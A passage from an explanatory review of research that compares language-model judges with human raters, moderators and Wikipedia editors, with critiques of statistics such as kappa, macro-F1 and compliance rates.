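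The gap also varied by language. In Bengali, the correlation between two models was 0.227 higher than the correlation between a model and a person. In Telugu, the difference was only 0.005. The samples were small, with 144 answers in Bengali and 166 in Telugu.

### Choosing between answers about health

On Samiksha's health questions, the models' agreement with each other was much clearer in pairwise comparisons than in ratings. In the comparisons, the average kappa was 0.445 between two models and 0.128 between a model and the native speakers. In standalone ratings, 14 existing models had average correlations of 0.18 with each other and 0.09 with people. Many of these models gave so many top marks that their ratings varied too little to correlate strongly.

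Mukherjee and colleagues give a few examples of what the models may be missing. In one, a Kannada speaker says that staff at the local health centre ask for money for everything and asks how to complain. The researchers think the models favoured detailed instructions for filing a complaint, while people also cared whether the answer recognised that the person might fear retaliation and would still depend on the centre afterwards.

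In another case, a Hindi speaker with a cat and a dog asked what everyday precautions would prevent allergies. The models favoured special air filters and vacuum cleaners, while people wanted the answer to start with washing hands and opening windows. Cost may explain the difference, but the researchers picked these cases by hand and say that they illustrate the gap without establishing its cause.

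### Scores as directions

Mukherjee and colleagues separate how widely a judge spreads its scores from which answers it prefers by treating each judge's scores as an arrow. Each answer has its own axis, and its score sets how far the arrow extends along that axis. They first subtract the judge's average from every score, so a generous judge and a strict one can have the same arrow.

The Pearson correlation is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Suppose a model scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, and a person scores them 2, 1 and 3. Subtracting the average of 2 gives the arrows (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1). Multiplying their numbers pair by pair and adding the results gives 1. Each arrow has a length of √2, so the cosine is 1 / (√2 × √2), or 0.5, and the angle is 60 degrees. An angle of 0 degrees means perfect correlation, and 90 degrees means none.

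If the model's scores were all twice as far from their average, its arrow would be twice as long but point in the same direction. The model would use more of the scale without agreeing any better with the person. For a single quality, the angle contains no more information than the correlation, but the arrows make it easier to see what pooling and training do.

### Pooling models reduces noise but keeps the shared view

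Pooling keeps any error that all the models make, so the average of their scores moves towards the judgement they have in common. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by pooling up to five models. They compared the pool's scores, and those of one held-out person, with the average of the other two people's scores. The table shows their angles converted to correlations. The columns for very large pools are estimates from the averaging formula introduced earlier.

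| Quality rated | One model | Five models | Very many models | One person | Very many people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Pooling models helped on all three qualities. For task quality, two models together did better than one person. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no pool of such models, however large, would match one person on the other two.

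That conclusion is probably too strong for hallucinations. Their estimate assumes that each added model brings a fixed fraction of the gain from the one before, but in their own figures that fraction grows as models are added. By the averaging formula, about eight similar models would match one person on hallucinations, but even a very large pool would fall just short of one person on linguistic acceptability.

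Still, matching one person is a low standard for a large pool of models. Averaging people's ratings also helps, and a large pool of people would do far better than a large pool of models on all three qualities. A developer with a limited budget would gain more from a second or third native speaker than from a sixth model.

### Training widened the scores but barely turned them

Mukherjee and colleagues also trained three open models on 5,683 human ratings of answers to other health questions, to try to make them judge more like Samiksha's raters. Before training, the models' scores were about a third as spread out as the human scores. Afterwards they were slightly more spread out than the human scores, so the models no longer gave almost everything full marks. But their average correlation with the human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

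The researchers split each model's change in scores into parts. In two of the three model families, 17% to 30% of the change, measured by squared length, stretched the model's earlier scores. At most 3.5% went towards the human scores, and most of the rest went in unrelated directions. A random change to the 405 answers they analysed would put about 0.25% in any one direction, so training probably moved the models' scores slightly towards the human scores.

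Adding a few human-rated examples to the prompt worked at least as well for Sarvam-M. Its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.106 to 0.184 without training, and a trained version given examples also reached 0.184. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, reached only 0.123 without examples. The benefit was smaller for Gemma 3, which rose from 0.124 to 0.166, and negligible for Aya Expanse, which stayed near zero.

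Each answer had only one human score, so the experiment can't show how much raters agree. A model can learn from ratings only what the raters have in common. If most of the variation came from individual taste, even a perfect training method would have gained little. The result therefore leaves open whether models can learn what these communities want. Repeating the experiment with three raters per answer would show whether the models or the ratings limited the result.

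### Agreement among models as evidence

High agreement among models shows that replacing one with another would change few verdicts, but it is weak evidence that a community would reach the same verdicts. On linguistic acceptability, for example, two models agreed as well as two people do, and someone who checked only that would have concluded that models could replace the people. Low agreement is more informative, because when models disagree, at least some of them must be wrong.

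A view that models share can also be right. In the support forums Gerard and Volkova studied, pooled models matched experts nearly as well as another expert would have. A developer can't tell from the models alone whether their shared view is right, so the check has to use raters who know the community, and the answers they rate have to be like those the model will judge. At least three people should rate each answer, so that the researcher can hold one rater out.

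The sample also has to be large enough. Using all 405 health answers, Mukherjee and colleagues identified several judges that did better than chance. When they split the answers into random halves, the judges identified in one half showed almost no agreement beyond chance with those identified in the other (kappa = 0.02). When model ratings match human ratings this weakly, 200 answers are too few to choose the best judge.

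### How far the raters represent a community

The three projects don't independently confirm each other. Sunayana Sitaram of Microsoft Research co-authored all of them, as well as the analysis by Mukherjee and colleagues, which reuses the human ratings from Pariksha and the first version of Samiksha. The low agreement between models and people on health questions comes from one set of human ratings, however many models have since scored the same answers. Any mistake in collecting those ratings would affect both papers that rely on them.

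The raters were also members of a community only in a broad sense. They shared a language with the people who might ask such questions, and many had written questions themselves, but they didn't belong to one group with agreed norms. The 15 question writers were aged 19 to 36, all but one had studied beyond high school, and all used chatbots regularly. One topic was care for older people, and an older villager who has never used a chatbot might want a very different answer on it.

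Even people with the same first language may disagree about what sounds natural. Pariksha includes a question about how the Kannada of North Karnataka differs from that of Bengaluru, and the differences include vocabulary and forms of address. On linguistic acceptability, two Kannada raters' scores correlated at only 0.19, compared with 0.50 for two Hindi raters. The same Kannada raters' scores correlated at 0.47 on task quality, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The Kannada figures are rough because they are based on only 121 answers, but some of the disagreement may come from raters who each judged correctly by the Kannada they grew up with.

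## Decisions made by voters, moderators and editors

The raters in India judged answers because researchers asked and paid them to. Communities judge text for their own purposes whenever a member votes, a moderator removes a comment or an editor undoes a change. There are millions of these decisions, and the people who made them usually cared about the result. But nobody made them to measure a norm, so we need to know what else influenced them.

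### What a vote, a removal and a revert record

A vote records that someone liked or disliked a comment enough to click, but that person may not belong to the community. *I understand your perspective* (2026) points out that anyone with a Reddit account can vote on r/ChangeMyView. A post that attracts outsiders may therefore get a score that the regulars would not have given it. Early comments and comments that already have high scores also collect votes for reasons unrelated to fit.

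Moderators and bots sometimes remove comments for reasons unrelated to their wording. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied moderation logs in which almost 40% of the comments appeared because moderators had put a whole thread under review. Moderators also remove comments because the author's account is too new. A comment that stays up is even harder to interpret, because moderators rely on users to report violations and may never have read a comment that nobody reported.

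Wikipedia editors who object to a change can revert it, which restores an earlier version of the page, or keep it and rewrite only the words they object to. Either way, the page history records one editor's objection at one moment. If the new version survives, other editors may have agreed with it, overlooked it or decided that it wasn't worth an argument. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites the article on "clean coal technology", in which editors produced 142 rewrites of 39 facts over three years. A researcher who took the "neutral" wording from one month could have found different wording the next.

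Communities also change their rules. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) tracked the rules of 5,225 subreddits and found that a subreddit's rules went 378 days on average without a change. Decisions made in one forum over several years may therefore follow several versions of its rules.

### How often moderators overrule each other

Alipour and colleagues used logs of 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 subreddits over five years. They used nothing after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, in case language models changed how people moderate. All 24 subreddits had chosen to publish their logs, and most are political or controversial, so they may not be typical.

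The researchers counted a comment as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on it. They treated the last action as the outcome. For example, if a keyword filter removes a comment, one moderator restores it and another removes it again, the comment is disputed and the outcome is removal. This method misses cases where a moderator disagrees with a colleague's decision but lets it stand, because no opposing action appears in the log.

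Alipour and colleagues report that one in seven cases was disputed. They get this figure, 13.5%, by dividing 578,251 disputed cases by the number of actions, but the logs cover only 3.7 million comments. If the 578,251 are actions, at most 8% of comments were disputed, because each dispute involves at least two actions. If they are comments, the share is about 16%.

It is also unclear how many of the disputes were between people. The study reports that 54% of disputed cases involved only human moderators, but also that 87% began with a bot and ended with a human, and fewer than 8% began and ended with a human. These figures can't describe the same set of cases, because every dispute among humans begins and ends with a human. Disputes among humans make up about 7% of all actions if the 54% figure is right, and about 1% if the 8% figure is.

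Many of the disputes with bots have little to do with norms. When a bot acted first and a human last, the bot had usually removed a comment that the human then restored. One filter treated a joke about being a "europoor" as racism. Another, meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics, removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren". A moderator who restores such a comment is correcting a crude filter, and probably no one on the team would object.

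In 11,587 pairs of opposite decisions by human moderators, the moderator who reversed a decision had served 51 days longer on average than the one who made it. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experienced moderators correcting less experienced ones. The difference could also arise because new moderators hesitate to overrule senior ones, even when the senior ones are wrong.

Some rules attract more disputes than others. Among comments with a usable reason in the log, trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (when users of one subreddit descend on another to disrupt it) were also more common among disputes, while formatting rules and spam caused few. This resembles the empathy study, where experts agreed most about behaviour visible in the text. A moderator can see whether a title has the right tag, but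 has to guess what an author intended before calling a comment trolling. The comparison between rules is complicated, though, because some of the disputes over hate speech began with a badly chosen keyword in a filter.

### Can models predict the outcome?

Alipour and colleagues gave six models a comment along with its subreddit's name, description and rules, and asked whether moderators should approve or remove the comment. They used 1,000 cases from each subreddit. Half of these were disputed, and each half had equal numbers of approvals and removals.

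They scored the models by macro-F1. The F1 score for one outcome, such as removal, combines precision (how many of the model's removals were right) and recall (how many of the real removals it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for removal and approval. When both outcomes are equally common, tossing a coin scores about 0.50 and always answering "remove" scores 0.33.

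| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Disputed, humans only | Undisputed, bot involved | Disputed, bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Every model did worse on disputed cases when only humans were involved, by 0.06 to 0.21, and better on them when a bot was involved. A comment that a moderator has restored after a keyword filter caught it is often plainly harmless, whereas a bot may remove a comment because of the author's account, which the models couldn't see.

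The differences between columns may partly reflect different mixes of approvals and removals. The researchers balanced the two outcomes among disputed and undisputed cases, but they don't say they did so separately for cases with and without bots. If one outcome dominates a column, guessing by coin toss would score below 0.50 there.

All six models are well behind today's strongest, but Alipour and colleagues doubt that better models will solve the problem. They trained a text classifier on the outcomes and measured how much reading a comment helped it:

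information in the text = log₂(probability of the real outcome after reading) − log₂(probability before reading)

If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand and the classifier gives the real outcome a probability of 0.8 after processing the comment, the text contributed 0.68 bits. A probability of 0.2 gives a value of −1.32 bits, because the text shifted the classifier's prediction toward the wrong outcome. Disputes among humans had lower values than undisputed human decisions, and the researchers conclude that the disputed cases are intrinsically harder.

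That claim is too strong, because the value depends on the classifier and on what it reads. One example is a removed comment whose author is glad that prices are recovering and mentions buying more at work. A person shown only that text would probably approve it, but the moderators could see the thread and perhaps knew the author. Without human judges who saw only what the models saw, we can't tell how much of the models' failure came from poor judgement and how much from missing context.

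### Training on a community's own removals

Models do much better after training on past removals from the same subreddit. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with small classifiers trained on individual subreddits. Across 97 subreddits, the classifiers had an average F1 of 0.81, while ChatGPT, which was given the subreddit's name, averaged 0.70. On r/fantasyfootball, the classifier scored 0.82 and ChatGPT scored 0.32. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap on r/AskHistorians, where a small trained model scored 77 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 38.

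Moderators therefore remove comments in fairly regular patterns that the older general-purpose models did not capture. On r/politics, for instance, users were accusing each other of being Russian spies, so the word "Russian" was a strong sign that moderators would remove a comment, a pattern that a newcomer might not expect even after reading every rule.

High scores in these tests don't mean that the trained models could settle disputes. Most comments that stay up are probably nowhere near breaking a rule, so they are fairly easy to tell from removed ones. Kim and colleagues also took their removed comments from ten months and the others from only two, so a classifier could score slightly higher by recognising references to older news. A model trained on removals also learns from the filters' uncorrected mistakes as well as from the moderators' judgement.

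### Members like the rules more than the decisions

Predicting moderators' decisions perfectly doesn't show that members approve of them. *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 798 people who had commented on the subreddit. Respondents saw reported comments with the surrounding discussion. For each comment, they said whether they would remove it and whether they thought the moderators would. They then rated the subreddit's five rules, and finally marked which rules each comment broke.

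Users' support for the rules was high, averaging between 3.5 and 4.5 out of 5, but their support for the moderators' decisions was much weaker. The correlation between users' opinions and those decisions ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the rule. It was lowest for the rule that a direct reply must challenge the poster's view, although users rated that rule 4.5. Users expected moderators to remove 39% of the comments reported under it, but the moderators had removed 80%.

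Users' own opinions correlated at 0.89 with their predictions of what moderators would do, even though asking people what their group would accept is meant to measure something different from what they accept themselves. These users seem to have had little besides their own opinions to go on. Reddit hides the text of removed comments, so members rarely see what moderators remove.

After reading the rules, users marked many more comments as violations, and their overall rate came closer to the moderators' removal rate. However, the correlation between users' judgments and the moderators' actual decisions hardly rose, so users were not much better at identifying which comments had been removed.

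The moderators weren't very consistent either. Four of them re-judged 134 old comments, most of which they had not handled before. They disagreed with each other on 14% (another passage in the paper gives 16%), while users disagreed with each other on 28% of the same comments. But when Koshy and colleagues compared these new judgements with the original decisions, the moderators differed from them 26% of the time and the users 30%.

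On these comments, moderators predicted their own team's decisions only slightly better than ordinary users did. The sample was small and deliberately included unusual cases, such as comments that moderators had removed without any report. A model that matched 74% of the original decisions in this sample would have done as well as a moderator, but anyone who treated those decisions as the truth would have judged it wrong about a quarter of the time.

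Fewer than one in ten of the people invited completed the survey, and it could not reach members who had left because they disliked the moderation. Reported comments are also the contentious ones, so users and moderators probably agree much more about the forum as a whole. Only one of the 20 subreddits approached, r/ChangeMyView, agreed to take part.

### Sending likely disputes to a panel

Moderation teams could reduce inconsistency by having several people judge each case, but few have the time. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built a system that picks out the cases where a panel would help most. It learns each moderator's habits from past decisions and predicts how every member of the team would vote on a new comment. It suggests a panel if the predicted votes are split, or if most of the team would probably disagree with the moderator handling the case.

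The team first simulated the method using comments that several crowdworkers had rated for toxicity. Each case sent to a panel got a second opinion, and a third if the first two differed. Sending about 30% of cases to panels made decisions nearly as consistent with the majority view as sending all of them. In a more realistic test, 34 crowdworkers applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness, and about 60% of cases had to go to panels to get the same benefit.

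Extra reviews improved consistency most when they went to cases where the first judge had probably gone against the majority. If a moderator approves a comment that the model predicts 80% of the team would remove, a second and third opinion will probably change the result. Sending the most evenly divided cases to panels did little for consistency, because the decision of a three-person panel is then almost as unpredictable as one person's.

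The system was 62% accurate at predicting whether the crowdworkers would disagree about a comment, the same as a human rater. This was barely better than always predicting agreement, which would have been right about 61% of the time, since the published precision and recall imply that the crowdworkers disagreed about only around 39% of the comments.

Most of the eight moderators interviewed wanted more consistent decisions, but they had practical objections. One said that after a three-day wait for a panel, a post is no longer active and the verdict doesn't matter. Another, who had a full-time job and a child, felt that agreeing with a fellow moderator most of the time was enough. Five thought that disagreements were rare in their communities, though the moderator from r/ChangeMyView admitted that moderators there rarely notice each other's decisions.

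Panel votes would also give researchers better evidence than ordinary logs, because each case would have several judgements, as long as those judgements were independent. One of the six moderators who tried the system said that if they were unsure and the model seemed certain, they would probably go with the model. If moderators do this often, later logs will partly record the model's output, and a study that finds agreement between models and moderators will partly be measuring the models' agreement with themselves.

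### Three verdicts on Wikipedia's neutrality policy

Wikipedia's neutrality policy is a useful test because it is written down in detail and editors apply it every day. Its rules include avoiding stating opinions as facts and preferring language that doesn't pass judgement. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared how editors, language models and crowdworkers apply the part of the policy on biased wording. They used passages that editors had changed for neutrality between 2004 and 2019, with the wording before and after each change.

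In the first test, GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium labelled 300 passages as biased or neutral. Half were originals and half were editors' rewrites. The models were given a minimal definition of neutrality, Wikipedia's definition, or Wikipedia's definition with extra detail about biased language, along with either no examples or ten. Neither the definition nor the examples made much difference. Average accuracy was 58% and the best result was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

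The models also erred in different directions. Given no examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the passages biased, while Mistral-Medium called too many neutral. The models did best when a passage contained an obviously loaded word, such as "brilliant", but such words also caused errors. For example, GPT-4 labelled a passage biased when it only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

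In a second experiment, GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased passages, either directly or after criticising the original. In half the runs, it had instructions to change only what was necessary.

| How GPT-4 rewrote the passages | Share of the editors' removed words that it also removed | Share of its removed words that the editors also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 77% | 37% |
| Directly, with only necessary changes | 67% | 47% |
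| After a critique | 89% | 29% |
| After a critique, with only necessary changes | 82% | 36% |
| Average | 79% | 37% |

GPT-4 found most of the words that editors objected to, but it also made many other changes. Not counting common words such as "the", it added or removed about 14 words per passage, compared with 4 for editors. Editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it deleted. In one passage, an editor removed only "unfortunately", but GPT-4 rephrased much of the sentence.

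The third group of judges, 147 crowdworkers, preferred GPT-4's rewrites to those by editors. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed them an original passage and both rewrites without saying who wrote which. The crowdworkers chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. The comparison covered only 44 passages, so the preference might be somewhat weaker or stronger on others.

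### Why the judges disagree about neutrality

The three results seem to conflict, but the judges were doing different jobs with different information.

| Judge | Decision | What the judge could see |
|---|---|---|
| One Wikipedia editor | Which words to change | The article, its sources and its history |
| A model detecting bias | Whether one passage was biased | The passage |
| A crowdworker | Which of two rewrites was more neutral | The original and both rewrites |

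The editor wanted to fix a problem in an article that other people had written and would continue to edit. A small deletion fixes the problem and is easy for others to check. Crowdworkers had no article to maintain, and a smoother sentence may have seemed more neutral to them. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's grammatical and stylistic changes influenced the ratings. GPT-4 would also have learned to write what people in general like, because it was trained on human preferences.

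The detection task was harder than it looks because an editor's rewrite may still be biased. One of the "neutral" passages still calls a wrestler's persona a gimmick. A model that labelled it biased would have been marked wrong, although the policy could arguably support that label. The models were less accurate on the rewrites (53%) than on the originals (63%). Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether mistaken labels could explain the poor results and found that they made little difference. But they considered only originals that might not have been biased, and didn't test for bias that editors had left in the rewrites.

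A fairer test would have had the models compare both versions and choose the more neutral one, as the crowdworkers did. Labels from a second editor would also have helped, because nobody knows how often two editors would agree on these passages. If they agreed only 75% of the time, 64% would look much less like a failure.

The detection figure comes from three models that were all available by early 2024, so it doesn't show how well current models apply the policy. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used newer models to rate the neutrality of encyclopedia articles, with a definition based on Wikipedia's policy. When the researchers reworded the prompt, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same and fewer than 5% flipped between positive and negative. The ratings may still differ from those of Wikipedia's editors, even though they are consistent.

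Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) said that model text often breaks the neutrality policy with an overly positive or promotional tone, and that they revised it heavily before using it. One of GPT-4's rewrites has this problem. The original text called the photographer Mathew Brady "noted", and the editor deleted the word. GPT-4's version, written after a critique, described him as widely recognised for his contributions to photography, which is longer and no more neutral.

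### Whose decision should count?

A community's own decisions can reasonably be treated as the standard, because moderators and editors know the context, answer to other members and are affected by the results. Crowdworkers who prefer a longer rewrite of a Wikipedia passage don't have to check the added words against a source. Their preference is useful evidence about readers, but it doesn't show that an editor who disagrees has misapplied the policy.

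A single editor's decision can be wrong by the community's own rules. One passage said that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which makes the claim stronger, while one of GPT-4's versions had "claims to treat". Most editors would probably prefer GPT-4's wording, but a study that scored it against this editor's wording would count it as an error. Asking several other editors would settle the question better than asking any number of crowdworkers.

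Even a moderation team's considered view is only one panel's view. Leibmann and colleagues note that community leaders on many platforms have enormous freedom in choosing rules. Their results suggest that members often welcome new rules, since comments about how a community was run became more positive after moderators added one. However, the improvement usually faded after about six months, and members who approve of a rule may not approve of each removal under it.

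Which decisions to use depends on what the model will do. A model that will sort a moderation queue should match the moderators, and the best reference is a set of cases that several moderators have judged separately. If the model will write replies, its developer also needs to know what members think, which removals can't show.

Moderators may have good reason to go against their members' views. The least popular rule on r/ChangeMyView forbids accusing people of arguing in bad faith. One moderator told Koshy and colleagues that the team adopted it because so many users didn't think such accusations were rude. A model trained on members' opinions would probably allow many of these accusations, which might harm a forum meant for people who are willing to change their minds.

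## Checking answers against written norms

Moderators, editors and most of the raters in the studies so far judged a text as a whole. Some researchers instead write down each norm and ask a judge a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether a reply recommends a dose. Answers to such narrow questions should depend less on the judge's taste, but a reply can follow every written norm and still be wrong for the person who receives it.

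### Turning a forum's habits into a list

Mittal and colleagues drew up a list of six norms for five subreddits about recovery from opioid use. They started with the subreddits' 42 written rules, dropped those that didn't concern text replies, and grouped the rest into norms such as respecting anonymity and avoiding self-promotion.

To find unwritten norms, the team picked 50 posts whose comments had very uneven scores and compared a high-scoring comment with a low-scoring one on each. Two graduate students with experience in substance use research noted why the high-scoring comment might have done better, and a third researcher helped them finalize the list. The team then added norms from 61 papers on online health communities.

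The researchers, rather than community members, explained why comments received the votes they did. One high-scoring comment was by someone who had been homeless and now, thanks to methadone, had an apartment, four cats and a dog. The coders noted that it shared experience, fought stigma and gave hope. Readers may have upvoted it for those reasons or for others, such as liking the pets. Asking members why they voted would have been a useful check on the list.

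### How GPT-4's replies fared

The team had GPT-4 reply to posts from these subreddits, and Llama 3 judged the replies against one norm at a time. The table shows some of the results and the judge's F1 score against human labels.

| Norm | Replies that followed it | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid self-promotion | 98.8% | 0.94 |
| Respect anonymity | 94.4% | 0.94 |
| Avoid information overload | 85.2% | 0.76 |
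| Use the community's own terms | 80.4% | 0.81 |
| Validate the person's feelings | 75.0% | 0.76 |
| Avoid prescriptive guidance | 65.0% | 0.74 |
| Match the support to the need | about 60% | 0.95 |
| Share lived experience | 30.0% | 0.71 |
| Cite sources | 5.1% | 0.70 |

GPT-4 did best on explicit rules about conduct. Mittal and colleagues suggest this is because its training data included such rules. The rules are also hard to break by accident. For example, a model has no clinic to promote, so it will rarely advertise one. GPT-4 did worse where it had to work out what someone wanted. For example, when one person asked about recovering without medication, it listed medications.

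The low 5.1% for citing sources is hard to interpret because there is no figure for members' own comments to compare it with. The high-scoring comments the team prints rely mostly on personal experience, so members might do badly on this norm too. The GPT-4 version is also from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

### Testing the judge on 50 replies per norm

To validate the judge, two graduate students labelled 50 replies for each norm, and a third annotator with clinical and research expertise settled their disagreements. Precision, recall and F1 ranged from 0.70 to 0.96.

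The judge's F1 of 0.94 on respecting anonymity may not show that it can detect violations. If about 94% of replies follow the norm, a sample of 50 contains only about three violations, and a judge that passed every reply would look nearly as good. The error analysis describes one violation that the judge missed, a reply asking the person to say more about how long they had used drugs. The annotators thought this might draw out identifying details.

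Avoiding prescriptive guidance was harder to judge, with an F1 of 0.74. In one case, a person wrote that their dose had dropped from 60 to 40 mg, and the reply only repeated those numbers, but the judge treated them as a recommendation. Errors like this make GPT-4 look worse than it was. The judge also counted phrases like "I completely understand your frustration" as claims of lived experience, so the 30% for that norm may be too high.

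The published scores don't show which way the errors usually went, because they must be averages over the two labels. For a single label, F1 lies between precision and recall, but on prescriptive guidance it is lower than both (0.77 and 0.75). The team also doesn't report how often the two students agreed before the third annotator stepped in, so we can't tell whether 0.74 is poor or about as good as a person would do.

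### A good kappa can hide a wrong compliance rate

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *The Culture Within* to show what one-sided errors do. They built a test, CultureLens, from descriptions of social norms in 75 countries. One norm is that people in Indonesia don't open gifts as soon as they receive them. Models gave advice about situations like this, and two model judges, Gemma and Qwen, labelled the advice as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the documented norm.

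Between them, three people labelled 65 of the same responses without seeing the judges' labels. All three labelled 20 of these, and one person labelled each of the other 45, for a total of 105 human labels. On whether a response was aligned, the kappa between people and judges was 0.72 for Gemma and 0.73 for Qwen.

Those are good figures, but the judge was stricter in about 86% of the disagreements. The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts for Gemma. The last column shows the result if the same number of disagreements were split almost evenly.

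| | Gemma and people | Disagreements split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Both say aligned | 49 | 49 |
| Neither says aligned | 41 | 41 |
| Only the person says aligned | 13 | 8 |
| Only the judge says aligned | 2 | 7 |
| Aligned according to people | 59.0% | 54.3% |
| Aligned according to the judge | 48.6% | 53.3% |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Kappa is almost the same in both columns, but the two compliance rates differ by about 10 points in one column and 1 point in the other. This gap is the difference between the counts of the two kinds of disagreement, divided by the total. For the larger gap, that is (13 − 2) / 105, or 10.5%. Anyone who reports a compliance rate from a model judge should therefore publish both counts.

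Arif and colleagues conclude that their alignment rates are conservative. That is reasonable for the overall level, but comparisons between conditions may still be inaccurate because the judges' error rate may differ between them. In this sample, Gemma rejected 13 of the 62 responses that people accepted (about a fifth). If both judges rejected acceptable responses at that rate in every condition, no condition could score much above 79%. Yet the judges labelled 95.5% of answers from the Qwen model under test as aligned when it was given both the country and the norm, compared with 74.5% when it was given only the country.

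So the judges must be stricter about some answers than others. They are probably strictest about vague ones, which are more common when nobody has told the model the norm. If so, the study overstates how much a model gains from being told the norm.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) also found that AI judges were strict. Three models and three experts checked whether research plans met the items in a rubric. When the experts thought a plan failed an item, the models agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they also failed plans that the experts would have passed. The researchers suspect that the models gave less credit for partly meeting an item.

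### Does writing a norm down raise agreement?

The kappas in the CultureLens test are far higher than the 0.13 between models and native speakers who compared answers to Indian health questions. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but agreement was likely higher in CultureLens because the judges checked each answer against the same written norm. For example, a judge could tell whether an answer advised putting the gift aside without knowing anything about Indonesia.

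This also limits what the agreement can show. When asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, one model suggested thermal baths, a book and a long walk. The documented norm is that free time revolves around family, so the advice was not fully aligned, even though many Hungarians might like it.

Written norms can still be ambiguous. Editors and models applied Wikipedia's neutrality policy differently, even though it is very detailed. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* tested 56 rules adapted from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models. For 20 of them, model judges disagreed with each other in more than half of the scenarios. In law, higher courts can settle such disputes, but AI training has no comparable safeguard, as He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*.

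Clearer wording may help models agree only with each other. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure for clarifying rubrics without using human ratings. On news summaries, it raised agreement among model judges by about 0.07, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, clearer instructions brought several models close to the human level, but the human judges had rewritten those instructions themselves. An automatic rewrite can give a vague word a definite meaning that isn't the one the community would choose.

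Offering only "yes" and "no" also raises agreement, partly because judges are more likely to agree by chance when they have fewer options. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), the macro-F1 between people and model judges was 0.72 to 0.76 with two options and 0.53 to 0.57 when judges could also give partial credit. Random guessing scores about 0.50 with two equally common labels and 0.33 with three. Borderline cases also remain with two options, but judges have to label them "yes" or "no".

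### One rule at a time or all at once

Mittal and colleagues gave their judge one norm per prompt, whereas a moderator reads a comment with all the forum's rules in mind. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) show that the verdict can change depending on whether a judge checks rules one at a time or all together. They gave six model judges 500 exchanges between users and chatbots, along with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. The judges checked each rule by itself and then the whole list.

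In one exchange, an exhausted parent asked whether it was safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin. The chatbot stated a typical dose and said it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this reply broke the rule against regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violations when it was given all 57 rules.

Liao and colleagues treat an exchange as breaking a list of rules if it breaks any one of them. They call a judge inconsistent if its verdict on the whole list differs from the one implied by its verdicts on each rule separately. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of exchanges when the list had two rules, and on 40–80% when it had all 57. Their verdicts on the whole list almost always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts they gave in the same response, so the inconsistency arose because they judged individual rules differently, and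 nearly always more leniently, when the other rules were present.

Part of the growth in disagreement arises because more rules give a judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in a random 2% of single-rule checks. Two separate runs through the same 57 rules would then disagree about 43% of faultless replies, compared with 8% for two rules. But random mistakes would make the whole-list verdict stricter about as often as more lenient, so they can't explain why the shift went almost entirely one way.

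The study has no human labels, so it doesn't establish which verdict is right. Some of the largest shifts were on rules such as "Be creative" and "Be warm". A judge given only "Be creative" might fault a plain answer to a plain question, and could sensibly overlook this once it also sees the rule about being clear and direct. Leniency is harder to defend in another case that Liao and colleagues give, in which a chatbot urged someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over the driving from a drunker friend. GPT-OSS-120B flagged a violation when given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, but rated the advice safe when given the full list.

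The researchers tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Effect on inconsistency |
|---|---|
| Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict | Fell for three judges, rose for two |
| Stating which rules outrank others | Fell for three judges, rose for two |
| Training one judge to match its own separate verdicts | Fell from 70.9% to 37.5% |
| Automatically rewriting the rules | Fixed 18% to 21% of exchanges and made about 4% inconsistent |

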